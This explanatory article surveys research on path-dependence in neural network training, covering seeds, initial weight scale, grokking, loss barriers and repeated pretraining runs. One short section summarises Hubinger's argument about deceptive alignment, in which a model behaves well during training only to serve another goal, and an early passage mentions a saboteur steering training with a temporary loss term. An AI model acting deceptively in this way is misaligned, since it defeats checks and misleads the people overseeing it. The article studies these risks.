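Suppose the starting weights for the loss with valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge at 0 follow a bell curve with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Fewer than one run in 10¹⁵ will start left of the ridge, so in practice every run will end at +1. But if a developer adds a temporary term to the loss that moves the weight to −0.2 and then removes it, ordinary training will take the weight to −1 and keep it there.

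The first commenter agreed that such a nudge would probably work but would not call this path-dependence, because the path makes almost no difference across the runs that actually occur. The two commenters were using different meanings from those distinguished earlier, dependence on the starting weights and sensitivity to changes in the recipe. Repeated runs are the right evidence for predicting what an unchanged recipe will produce, but they provide very little evidence about what a developer or saboteur could achieve by changing it on purpose.

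### What it would mean for AI alignment

Hebbar and Hubinger argue that strong path-dependence would help with some parts of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers may be able to work out a model's goals only while it is fairly simple. If its main traits persist, a check halfway through training will still be valid for the finished model, and a model that answers honestly at that stage is more likely to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. If later training rebuilds the model's circuits, the check may be worthless.

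Early corrections would also be more effective, provided they change the circuits that control behaviour. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that some corrections might be only "shallow patches" that later training erases. Bad traits would persist too, so a developer who discovered a problem late might have to return to an early checkpoint.

The main disadvantage of strong path-dependence is less consistency between laboratories. If one company found a procedure that produced a safe model, another could follow it with small differences and get an unsafe one. Companies would then have to copy each other's procedures very closely. The danger would be smaller if the same differences also made the model less capable, because the second company would notice that something had gone wrong. Strong path-dependence would also make it harder to design training that reliably favours one kind of solution, such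 as the simplest.

History could also affect the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger argues that the order of learning is crucial. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen learned to go right instead. If training corrects such substitutes before the model understands that it is in training, deception would not improve its performance further, so gradient descent would not favor it.

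Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the intended goal is complex, because most of the early gains come from understanding the world. A model would then understand its training while its goals were still wrong, and deception could improve its score. So even if training history matters, it may not favour safety. At the time, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path-dependence.

### Different answers for different training processes

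Robert Kirk, another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, expected some machine learning training processes to be highly path-dependent and others not. He pointed to reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. He added that low path-dependence is harder to establish, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. Hubinger agreed, and said that researchers should treat path-dependence as something they can change by choosing how to train.

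One commenter expected the path-dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning, and much less from ordinary pretraining. Another proposed that path-dependence is low for a model's loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal representations. Juneja and colleagues' results for BERT on the sentence task fit that proposal. Their RoBERTa results support Kirk's view, since a different pretraining recipe was enough to remove the clear clusters.

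## The case that different histories reach the same result

Some researchers accept that every training run takes its own route through weight space but expect most routes to lead to much the same model. One reason is that simple solutions may be far easier to reach than complicated ones. Different networks also seem to learn natural data in a similar order, and capable models seem to organise information in similar ways. Late in training, a process known as grokking might even erase differences that arose earlier.

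### Simple solutions are easier to reach

An untrained network with random weights computes a function, since it gives an output for every input. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function. P(f), the probability that a random draw of the weights gives the function f, tends to be much higher for simple functions than for complex ones. For example, many settings keep the output negative, which makes the network always answer "no", whereas a rule with dozens of exceptions needs many weights to have particular values.

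Training data then rules out most functions. If S is the set of training examples, and P(S) is the total of P(f) over all the functions that fit them, the probability of each fitting function becomes

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

This is how often f would turn up if someone drew random weights again and again and kept only the networks that got every training example right. That would take impossibly long for a real network, but Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that ordinary training gives roughly the same probabilities. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the step-by-step training method described earlier. Statisticians call P(f | S) a Bayesian posterior.)

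Suppose only three functions fit the training examples, with these invented probabilities:

| Function | P(f) | P(f \| S) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.0080 | 80% |
| More complicated | 0.0015 | 15% |
| Most complicated | 0.0005 | 5% |
| Total | P(S) = 0.0100 | 100% |

If Mingard and colleagues are right, about 80% of runs will end with the simplest function, so two runs will compute the same function about two-thirds of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665). If the developer adds a training example that the simplest function gets wrong, P(S) falls to 0.0020, and the probabilities of the other two functions rise to 75% and 25%.

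According to the theory, runs can therefore differ, but a researcher can work out how often each result will occur without knowing anything about the route training took. Hebbar and Hubinger said strong path-dependence would rule out this kind of fixed rule for comparing finished solutions.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match in terms of basins. If the weights that compute one function fill a vastly larger region than the weights that compute another, more random starts will probably lead downhill into the larger region. They offer this as an informal argument, and it holds only if the regions differ so much in size that other influences on the path training takes hardly matter.

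To test the claim, they trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used 10,000 training images, and they identified the resulting function by its answers on 100 test images. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs. An approximate calculation of P(f | S) found the same functions, and the calculated probability of each was usually within a factor of ten of the share of runs that produced it.

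Replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones made the match much worse. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the calculated probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training follows P(f | S) closely only when the data has a simple pattern that a few functions capture far better than the rest.

The small number of test images also makes the runs look more alike than they are. About half of the runs gave the same set of answers. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are roughly independent, so with 1,000 similar images, the most common set of answers might occur in only about one run in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment provides no evidence about unusual inputs, on which the two clusters of BERT models differed most.

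In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) has since narrowed the claim to very wide networks in which all the weights except those in the last layer stay close to their starting values. These networks mostly learn to combine features that their random starting weights already provide. Mingard also trained a network designed for images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its average score was within 1.4 percentage points of the calculated one, but the images it classified correctly were different from those the calculation predicted. For two of the images, the calculation predicted errors about 75% of the time, while the trained networks got them wrong only about 5% of the time.

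This result counts against P(f) as a full explanation, but it doesn't show that history matters. About 95% of the trained networks were right on those two images, so they agreed. Mingard found another case in which training made runs more alike than the formula predicts. When the starting weights came from a much wider range, a single draw from the calculated distribution got 41% of digits wrong on average. Trained networks got about 10% wrong, which is roughly what a majority vote over many draws would achieve.

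### Networks take similar routes

Weights are a poor basis for comparing networks with different architectures, so Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared predictions instead. They treated a network as a point in "prediction space", whose coordinates are the probabilities the network gives to every possible label for every image. If two networks give label c of image n the probabilities pₙ(c) and qₙ(c), the distance between them is

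d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where N is the number of images. For one image with two possible labels, the distance is 0 if both networks give probabilities of 90% and 10%. It is 0.11 if one of them is undecided at 50% and 50%, and 0.51 if they favour opposite labels at 90%.

Some networks also learn faster than others, so Mao and colleagues compared networks that had made equal progress. They measured progress from the point where a network gives every label the same probability to the point where it gives the correct answers.

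"The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold" mapped about 150,000 models by their predictions. The models differed in architecture, size, optimizer, starting weights and other settings. The space of possible predictions had at least a million dimensions, but three captured 76% of the structure in the distances between models. Different architectures followed distinguishable routes through this space during training, while the optimizer and other details made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same route as smaller ones of a similar design, only faster. Some networks started in a very different part of the space because they had first learned random labels, but they soon joined the usual route once they trained on the correct labels.

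The last result is good evidence for convergence because those networks began with a misleading history. But the distance is an average over images, so it can hide rare disagreements, which might be what a safety tester cares about most. If two networks give identical predictions on 9,900 of 10,000 images and assign 90% probability to opposite labels on the other 100, the distance between them is only about 0.005.

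In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recorded how many copies classified each image correctly at different points in training. Most images were classified correctly by either nearly all the copies or nearly none. If the copies had learned independently, about 16 of the 27 would have classified a typical image correctly at 60% accuracy. As training went on, images moved from being classified correctly by nearly none of the copies to nearly all of them, which shows that the copies were learning the images in a similar order.

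Hacohen and colleagues found that networks trained on different random parts of a dataset learned to classify images in a similar order. Stronger architectures first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then learned others. The order depended on both the data and the learning method. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the same data in a different order, and the networks' shared order disappeared on artificial datasets designed for the purpose and on real images with shuffled labels.

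When runs learn things in the same order, the previous section's argument from early learning is weaker, because early learning can make runs differ only if they learn different things first.

Hacohen and colleagues also tested their 27 networks on images unlike the training data, including photographs from another collection, computer-generated pictures and random pixels. The networks always agreed more often than chance, but agreement fell as the images became less natural and less like the training set. Agreement on ordinary test images therefore overstates how alike the networks are in general.

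### Do capable models represent the world alike?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. Two inputs are close together in the network if their lists are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that as models become more capable, their representations move towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models differ in architecture, objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

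Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. Given 1,000 captioned pictures, a researcher finds the ten pictures closest to a given one in a vision model, and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If four of the ten match, the score for that picture is 0.4, and the alignment between the two models is the average score over all the pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. Better language models were also more aligned with vision models, although the two kinds of model were trained on entirely different data.

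Huh and colleagues suggest that representations converge because fewer of them work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to be capable of expressing the best representation, if there is one. Both explanations imply that history should matter less as models grow. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited when the inputs carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

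*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenges the evidence by showing that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. Larger models tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which creates more chances for accidental correlation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models will tend to get a higher top score by chance.

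To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched those of the other, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each similarity score followed the language model's capability.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, before correction | After correction |
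|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape of the representation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

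Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overall trend may have vanished because Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the highest score across layers, so wider convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes it hard to interpret the contrast between neighbours and overall shape.

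Even if representations converge, researchers have reasons to doubt that they are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligned but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are converging to. The probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot show whether two models represent the same thing or merely respond to things that tend to occur together. If cows nearly always appear on grass, for example, one model might respond to cows and another to grass. The two would look alike until someone tested them on an image of a cow on a beach.

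*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that models can have similar representations but behave differently. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and finds that they agree mainly in the layers that process the input, less in those that lead to a decision, and most on hard problems where their reasoning fails. Training reduced the models' similarity on the CKA measure from 0.864 to 0.612, so some of the similarity between trained models probably comes from their shared architecture. However, Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA scores can be inflated, so the exact figures need caution.

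None of these comparisons was designed to measure path-dependence, since the models differ in much more than their seeds. If models with different data and architectures converge, repeated runs of one training recipe probably will too. But models that agree on which inputs are neighbours can still give different answers.

### Grokking and the erasure of history

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later, often suddenly. During the delay, the network may replace a solution that memorises the examples with one that captures the general rule. If so, differences between the early solutions of two runs could disappear.

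One possible cause is weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the earlier network with two weights, a and b, the output ab should equal 1. A run that has reached a = 4 and b = 0.25 has zero loss, so the data alone would not change its weights. Weight decay shrinks both weights, but it shrinks a more because a is larger. The output drops just below 1, and the next gradient step corrects it mainly by raising b. After many repetitions, both weights end up close to 1. A run that first reached a = 0.5 and b = 2 will end at nearly the same place.

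The erasure is incomplete, however, because a run whose weights are both negative will end with both near −1. In larger networks, the slow drift can also change how the network handles new inputs. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) likens this change to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and finds that afterwards all the weights are specialised for the target function.

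*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference presentation by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and others, compared grokking with steady learning, in which performance on training examples and new ones improves together. The comparison covered three tasks, which were classifying the phases of the Ising model (a simple model of a magnet), modular addition, and recognising handwritten digits. On all three, both routes led to the same features, meaning the properties of the input that the network uses. But the networks differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded those features.

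*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025), a fuller paper on the first two tasks, explains how they did this. They kept the data and architecture the same and multiplied the starting weights by a constant. Larger starting weights favoured memorisation and produced grokking.

In the Ising task, the network classifies a 16 × 16 grid of up and down arrows as being in its ordered phase, where the arrows tend to line up, or its disordered phase. Whichever route a network had taken, its final-layer neurons tracked the grid's energy, which rises with the number of neighbouring arrows that point in opposite directions. In modular addition, both kinds of network broke the numbers into waves of different frequencies, and each neuron responded mainly to one frequency.

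Manning-Coe and colleagues then deleted the smallest weights to test how compressible each network was. On modular addition, some steadily trained networks were about five times as compressible as those that had grokked. Deleting 95% of the weights in the most compressible network reduced its accuracy by 5%. This advantage disappeared with larger batches, and there was no clear pattern in the Ising task.

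The finding that the features were the same is weaker than it sounds. Manning-Coe and colleagues chose Ising examples to make energy the dominant feature, which left less room for the two routes to diverge. In the most compressible modular-addition networks, the wave pattern had also begun to break down. The comparison identifies the main feature each network uses, but two networks that share it could still differ on inputs where that feature gives no clear answer.

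Also, grokking can erase the effects of a network's early history only if the developer trains the network long enough for grokking to occur. The Ising networks trained for 100,000 passes through just 300 examples, far more repetition than a large language model gets.

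## Whether training forgets its starting point

Given enough time, weight decay can make the weights of two runs nearly the same, even if they were very different. Two recent studies tested how far ordinary training does this. One found that common training methods largely erase the effect of the size of the starting weights. The other found that changing a single starting weight is enough to lead a network to a different solution. These findings are compatible because they concern different aspects of the starting weights.

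### Starting weights of different sizes

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, most of them using the nine-layer ResNet-9 architecture. They multiplied each network's random starting weights by one of 25 scale factors between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a conventional choice. They trained every combination of scale factor, five optimizers and five batch sizes with ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks.

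Plain SGD, the simplest of the five optimizers, follows each batch's gradient directly. The second uses momentum, the running average of recent gradients described earlier. Adam also divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, and Muon rescales the update for a whole layer's weights at once.

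For each training method, Das and colleagues averaged test accuracy over the ten seeds at every scale. The gap between the best and worst scale is their measure of "initialization memory". With a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, plain SGD and Adam gave very different results:

| Starting scale | Plain SGD, test accuracy | Adam, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
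| 0.5 | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 87.6% |
| 1.8 | 62.0% | 86.1% |
| 2.5 | 58.6% | 84.5% |

Across all 25 scales, the gap was 26.5 percentage points for plain SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam has no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain why the last three had much smaller gaps than SGD.

The networks trained with plain SGD classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale, so their training scores would not have shown that some of them were much worse on new images. At the largest scale, plain SGD had about 60% accuracy on held-out images when it first fitted the training set and 61% at the end. Adam went from 80% to 86% over the same period, so it kept improving on held-out images when it had almost no training errors left to correct.

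The gap hardly changed when Das and colleagues trained with plain SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. With a batch size of 16, for example, it was 21.9 points instead of 22.8. They ran this test with only one seed and five scales, but the choice of seed is unlikely to explain an effect so close to zero.

Changing the recipe did help. With the usual recipe for this kind of network (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and randomly flipped and shifted training images), SGD reached 94.2% accuracy at both the smallest and the largest scale, the highest in the study. Das and colleagues tested only those two scales, so accuracy could still differ somewhere in between, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

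### Why small steps preserve the starting scale

The earlier two-weight network, with output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)², shows why plain SGD can remember its starting scale. If the learning rate is extremely small, training follows a smooth path called gradient flow, along which the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

The rate of change of a² is 2a times the first rate, or −2ab(ab − 1). The rate of change of b² is 2b times the second, which is also −2ab(ab − 1). Since a² and b² always change by the same amount, the difference between them,

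D = a² − b²,

never changes. A run that starts at a = 4 and b = 0 has D = 16 and ends at about a = 4.01 and b = 0.25. A run that starts at a = 1 and b = 0 has D = 1 and ends at about a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. Both networks output 1, and training for longer would not bring their weights any closer. Das and colleagues prove that the same kind of quantity stays constant in networks with many layers, provided that each layer only multiplies and adds.

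Now add a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss, which has the effect of weight decay. The rate for a gains a term −λa and the rate for b gains −λb. As a result, a² shrinks by an extra 2λa² per unit of time and b² by an extra 2λb². The other terms still cancel, which leaves

dD/dt = −2λD, so D(t) = D(0)e^(−2λt).

The half-life of D is log(2)/(2λ), or about 35 units of time for λ = 0.01. After 350 units, D has fallen about a thousandfold, from 16 to 0.016 in the first run, and both runs are close to a = b = 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps, so each halving takes about 35,000 steps.

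### Three clocks

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three "clocks" instead, each of which adds up one influence over all the steps of training. If η is the learning rate at each step and B is the batch size, the clocks are

- the penalty clock, λ × (sum of η)
- the SGD clock, (1/B) × (sum of η²)
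- the adaptive clock, the sum of η.

The penalty clock follows from the calculation above. Its time t is the sum of the learning rates, so D falls to e⁻² (about 14%) of its previous value each time t increases by 1.

The SGD clock exists because real training takes finite steps, which don't follow gradient flow exactly. If g = ab − 1 is the current error, one step of gradient descent changes D to D(1 − η²g²). The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow, leaving only a much smaller term in η². With η = 0.001 and g = 1, a step reduces D by one millionth of its value.

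If every step used all the data, even this slow forgetting would stop once the network fitted the data, because g would be zero. Small batches keep it going because each batch has a slightly different best answer, so g keeps fluctuating around zero. Larger batches average out more of the fluctuation, which makes the typical g² proportional to 1/B, so the network forgets more slowly.

The adaptive clock applies to optimizers such as Adam. Adam multiplies the gradients of a and b by different factors, say p and q, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and they change D by −2ηgab(p − q) in each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, η is a thousand times larger than η², so D can change far more quickly. However, the clock gives only how fast D can move, and D may not move towards zero. When Das and colleagues trained a two-weight network with Adam on all the data at once, D went from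 −35 to about −27 and then stopped because the gradient had vanished. When they used varying batches, D reached zero.

The clocks explain the ResNet-9 results fairly well. The readings below treat the learning rate as constant, although it fell during training in the experiments.

| Training method | Batch size | Learning rate | Clock reading after 300 passes | Gap between scales (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
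| Plain SGD | 128 | 0.001 | SGD clock: 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| Plain SGD | 16 | 0.001 | SGD clock: 0.05 | 22.8 |
| Plain SGD | 128 | 0.01 | SGD clock: 0.07 | 23.8 |
| Plain SGD | 16 | 0.01 | SGD clock: 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Plain SGD | 128 | 0.1 | SGD clock: 7.3 | 8.1 |
| SGD with penalty, λ = 0.001 | 128 | 0.01 | Penalty clock: 0.9 | 17.4 |
| SGD with penalty, λ = 0.005 | 128 | 0.01 | Penalty clock: 4.7 | 0.9 |

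Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 raises the reading in the first row to only 0.012, which explains why the longer training made so little difference. Raising the learning rate is much more effective, because a tenfold increase makes the SGD clock run a hundred times faster.

Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about real networks, whose layers do more than multiply and add. Under plain SGD, the gap was slightly smaller in networks with 56 and 110 layers (24.2 and 20.4 points) than in ResNet-9, but it had a different cause. With large starting weights, the deeper networks often failed to learn even the training images.

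In these experiments, the settings that removed the effect of a network's starting scale also tended to make it more accurate. Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes from the training process rather than from the prior given by random weights. If the link with accuracy holds more widely, developers who tune their training for performance will usually remove the effect of the starting scale without trying to. Large language models are commonly trained with AdamW or similar optimizers, which suggests that their training may also remove this effect, but the study included no language models.

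### The scale is not the draw

The study varied the size of the starting weights. It did not test whether changing the seed, which gives a different random draw of weights of the same size, leads to a different network. Averaging over ten seeds removes most of the difference between seeds before the comparison.

One of the study's own results shows path-dependence even though the gap between scales remained small. With a batch size of 16, the usual SGD recipe became erratic. Some seeds nearly diverged in the first pass through the data and never fully recovered, so accuracy at the smallest scale averaged 86.5% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Das and colleagues reasonably call this a problem of training stability, not memory, and suggest that a gentler start would fix it. But the trouble in the first pass still affected the finished network 200 passes later, which is path-dependence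 in the ordinary sense.

### Loss barriers and matching neurons

To find out whether individual runs reach the same solution, researchers often look at the loss between them. They take the weights of two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, and compute the loss of the mixtures αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ as α goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two networks' own losses:

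barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually treat them as lying in the same basin. The test is informative only if the path is straight, because curved low-loss paths may connect most or all of the solutions that training finds.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when a network's solution becomes settled. They copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images, and measured how much the error rose along the straight line between the copies' weights. They called the network stable if the rise was below 2%. Image classifiers were unstable at first but became stable early in training, after which a new data order no longer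 sent them to a different basin.

Two networks can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. In the two-weight network, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, the output is 0 and the loss is ½, so the barrier is ½.

The arbitrary numbering of neurons can create a barrier in the same way. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of its input by adding the outputs of two neurons, one with input weight 1 that responds to positive inputs and one with input weight −1 that responds to negative inputs. If a second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, averaging the two networks gives each neuron an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Researchers therefore use matching algorithms to renumber one network's neurons so that they match the other's as closely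 as possible, and then measure the barrier again. If the barrier disappears, it was due only to the numbering.

### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues gave their copies different data orders for all the remaining training, so their test could not separate the network's own sensitivity from the effect of continual new disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed one copy's weights. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with fully repeatable arithmetic, so the weight change was the only difference between them. Without that change, the two copies ended up identical.

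They did this mainly with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10. They measured the size of each change relative to the network's starting weights. Some changes imitated one extra training step on a different batch, and others went in random directions.

At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks, and so was changing just one of roughly a million weights by the same proportion. The single-weight change is much smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so rounding alone could send two runs with the same seed to different basins.

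The sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps out of 25,000. In the second half of training, only changes of about 10% produced any barrier. Early on, the direction of the change hardly mattered, which suggests that the sensitivity came from the state of the network and not from the particular change. Later, changes that imitated a training step had more effect than random ones.

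Matching the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues infer that the networks had learned different functions, not just the same function with the neurons in a different order. The inference isn't conclusive, since a better matching algorithm might lower the barriers. But earlier researchers had used similar algorithms to reduce barriers between networks with entirely different starting weights, so a complete failure on networks that began almost identical supports their inference.

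Two other results support their interpretation. Networks with higher barriers between them differed more in their internal activity. Averaging the outputs of networks helps only if they make different mistakes, and when Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two copies, the combination was more accurate when the copies' internal activity differed more.

All of these networks still reached between 88% and 90% test accuracy. Kwok and colleagues did not measure how many images two copies classified differently, so it is unclear how much their behaviour differed.

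Wider networks with fewer layers diverged less, as did networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start, but combining the two did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very beginning of training. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on weight decay and batch size, so the study doesn't settle whether either one helps.

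The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences typically grow exponentially. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew that way here.

### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks were usually far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They changed the weights near the start of fine-tuning by three different amounts:

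| Size of the change | Final distance between the weights | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the change a thousand times larger barely affected how far apart the copies ended up, and they stayed in the same basin in every case. The distance between two runs' weights is therefore a poor guide to whether they reached different solutions.

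Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. One of these tasks was deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and there the same checkpoint was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91% compared with 84% for the earliest. In some tests on mathematics problems, longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights.

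These results are evidence against Juneja and colleagues' suggestion that more pretraining would remove the clusters they found among fine-tuned models. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained model may fit its original data so closely that fine-tuning becomes fragile.

### Forgetting and diverging at once

The two-weight network can forget the scale of its start and amplify a small detail of it in the same run. With the penalty included, adding the rates for a and b gives

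d(a + b)/dt = (1 − λ − ab)(a + b).

If a + b starts positive, it can never become negative, because its rate of change falls to zero as a + b approaches zero. The initial sign of a + b therefore determines whether the run ends near a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

Suppose λ = 0.01 and one run starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.499, while another starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.501. The starting points are 0.002 apart, but the first run ends close to (1, 1) and the second close to (−1, −1), about 2.8 apart. Training has magnified the difference about 1,400 times. A run that starts at a = 4 and b = 0 also ends close to (1, 1), so the final weights retain almost no information about the size of the starting weights.

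The example also suggests why timing matters. At the start, a nudge of 0.002 can change the sign of a + b, but once a run is near (1, 1), changing the sign would require lowering a + b by about 2.

Real networks also seem to combine forgetting and divergence. In experiments by Das and colleagues, Adam erased most of the effect of the starting scale, but in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, it made networks more sensitive to tiny changes. The two studies used different networks and learning rates, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a method can erase most of the effect of the starting scale without bringing individual runs together.

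The comparison with the two-weight network is imperfect because its two solutions behave identically, while those of Kwok and colleagues apparently don't. Together, the two studies suggest that a well-tuned training recipe makes average accuracy predictable whatever the scale of the starting weights, but doesn't determine which of many similarly accurate networks a particular run will produce.

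## How alike models from repeated runs are

Researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the results differ. Language models trained this way usually reach almost the same average loss and develop in similar stages. The finished models still give different answers to many individual questions, and occasionally a run goes badly wrong.

### Fifty pretraining runs

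Pretraining is expensive, so most language models are pretrained only once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, an existing family of open models. The new runs used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of English text, about 300 billion tokens long.

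The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the documents. The training program shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so the seed also affected which pieces of text appeared in the same sequence.

Most runs developed in much the same way. Their scores on multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to recognise linguistic properties such as parts of speech. The classifiers' accuracy followed a similar course for every seed, and the curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

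Individual answers matched less well. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Between models trained with different seeds, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally common options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

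These models are small and get many questions wrong, so they have many chances to disagree. More capable models would agree more often simply because both would be right more often. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests being unreliable rather than to real differences in bias.

Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs whose training loss suddenly jumped. To see how they diverged, the researchers computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. A normal run passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never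 made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier states. These departures from the normal order began long before their test scores dropped.

Hebbar and Hubinger asked whether a researcher can stop training halfway and predict how a model will turn out. Such a map could not predict a run's score relative to other seeds that early. It needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to give a reliable prediction, so it would have saved little computing time. Among the ten largest models, the number of checkpoints a run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores, but with only ten runs, most of that success comes from separating two bad runs from eight normal ones. Among the models with 160 million weights, which had no outliers, the same method accounted for 3%.

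### When runs converge and diverge

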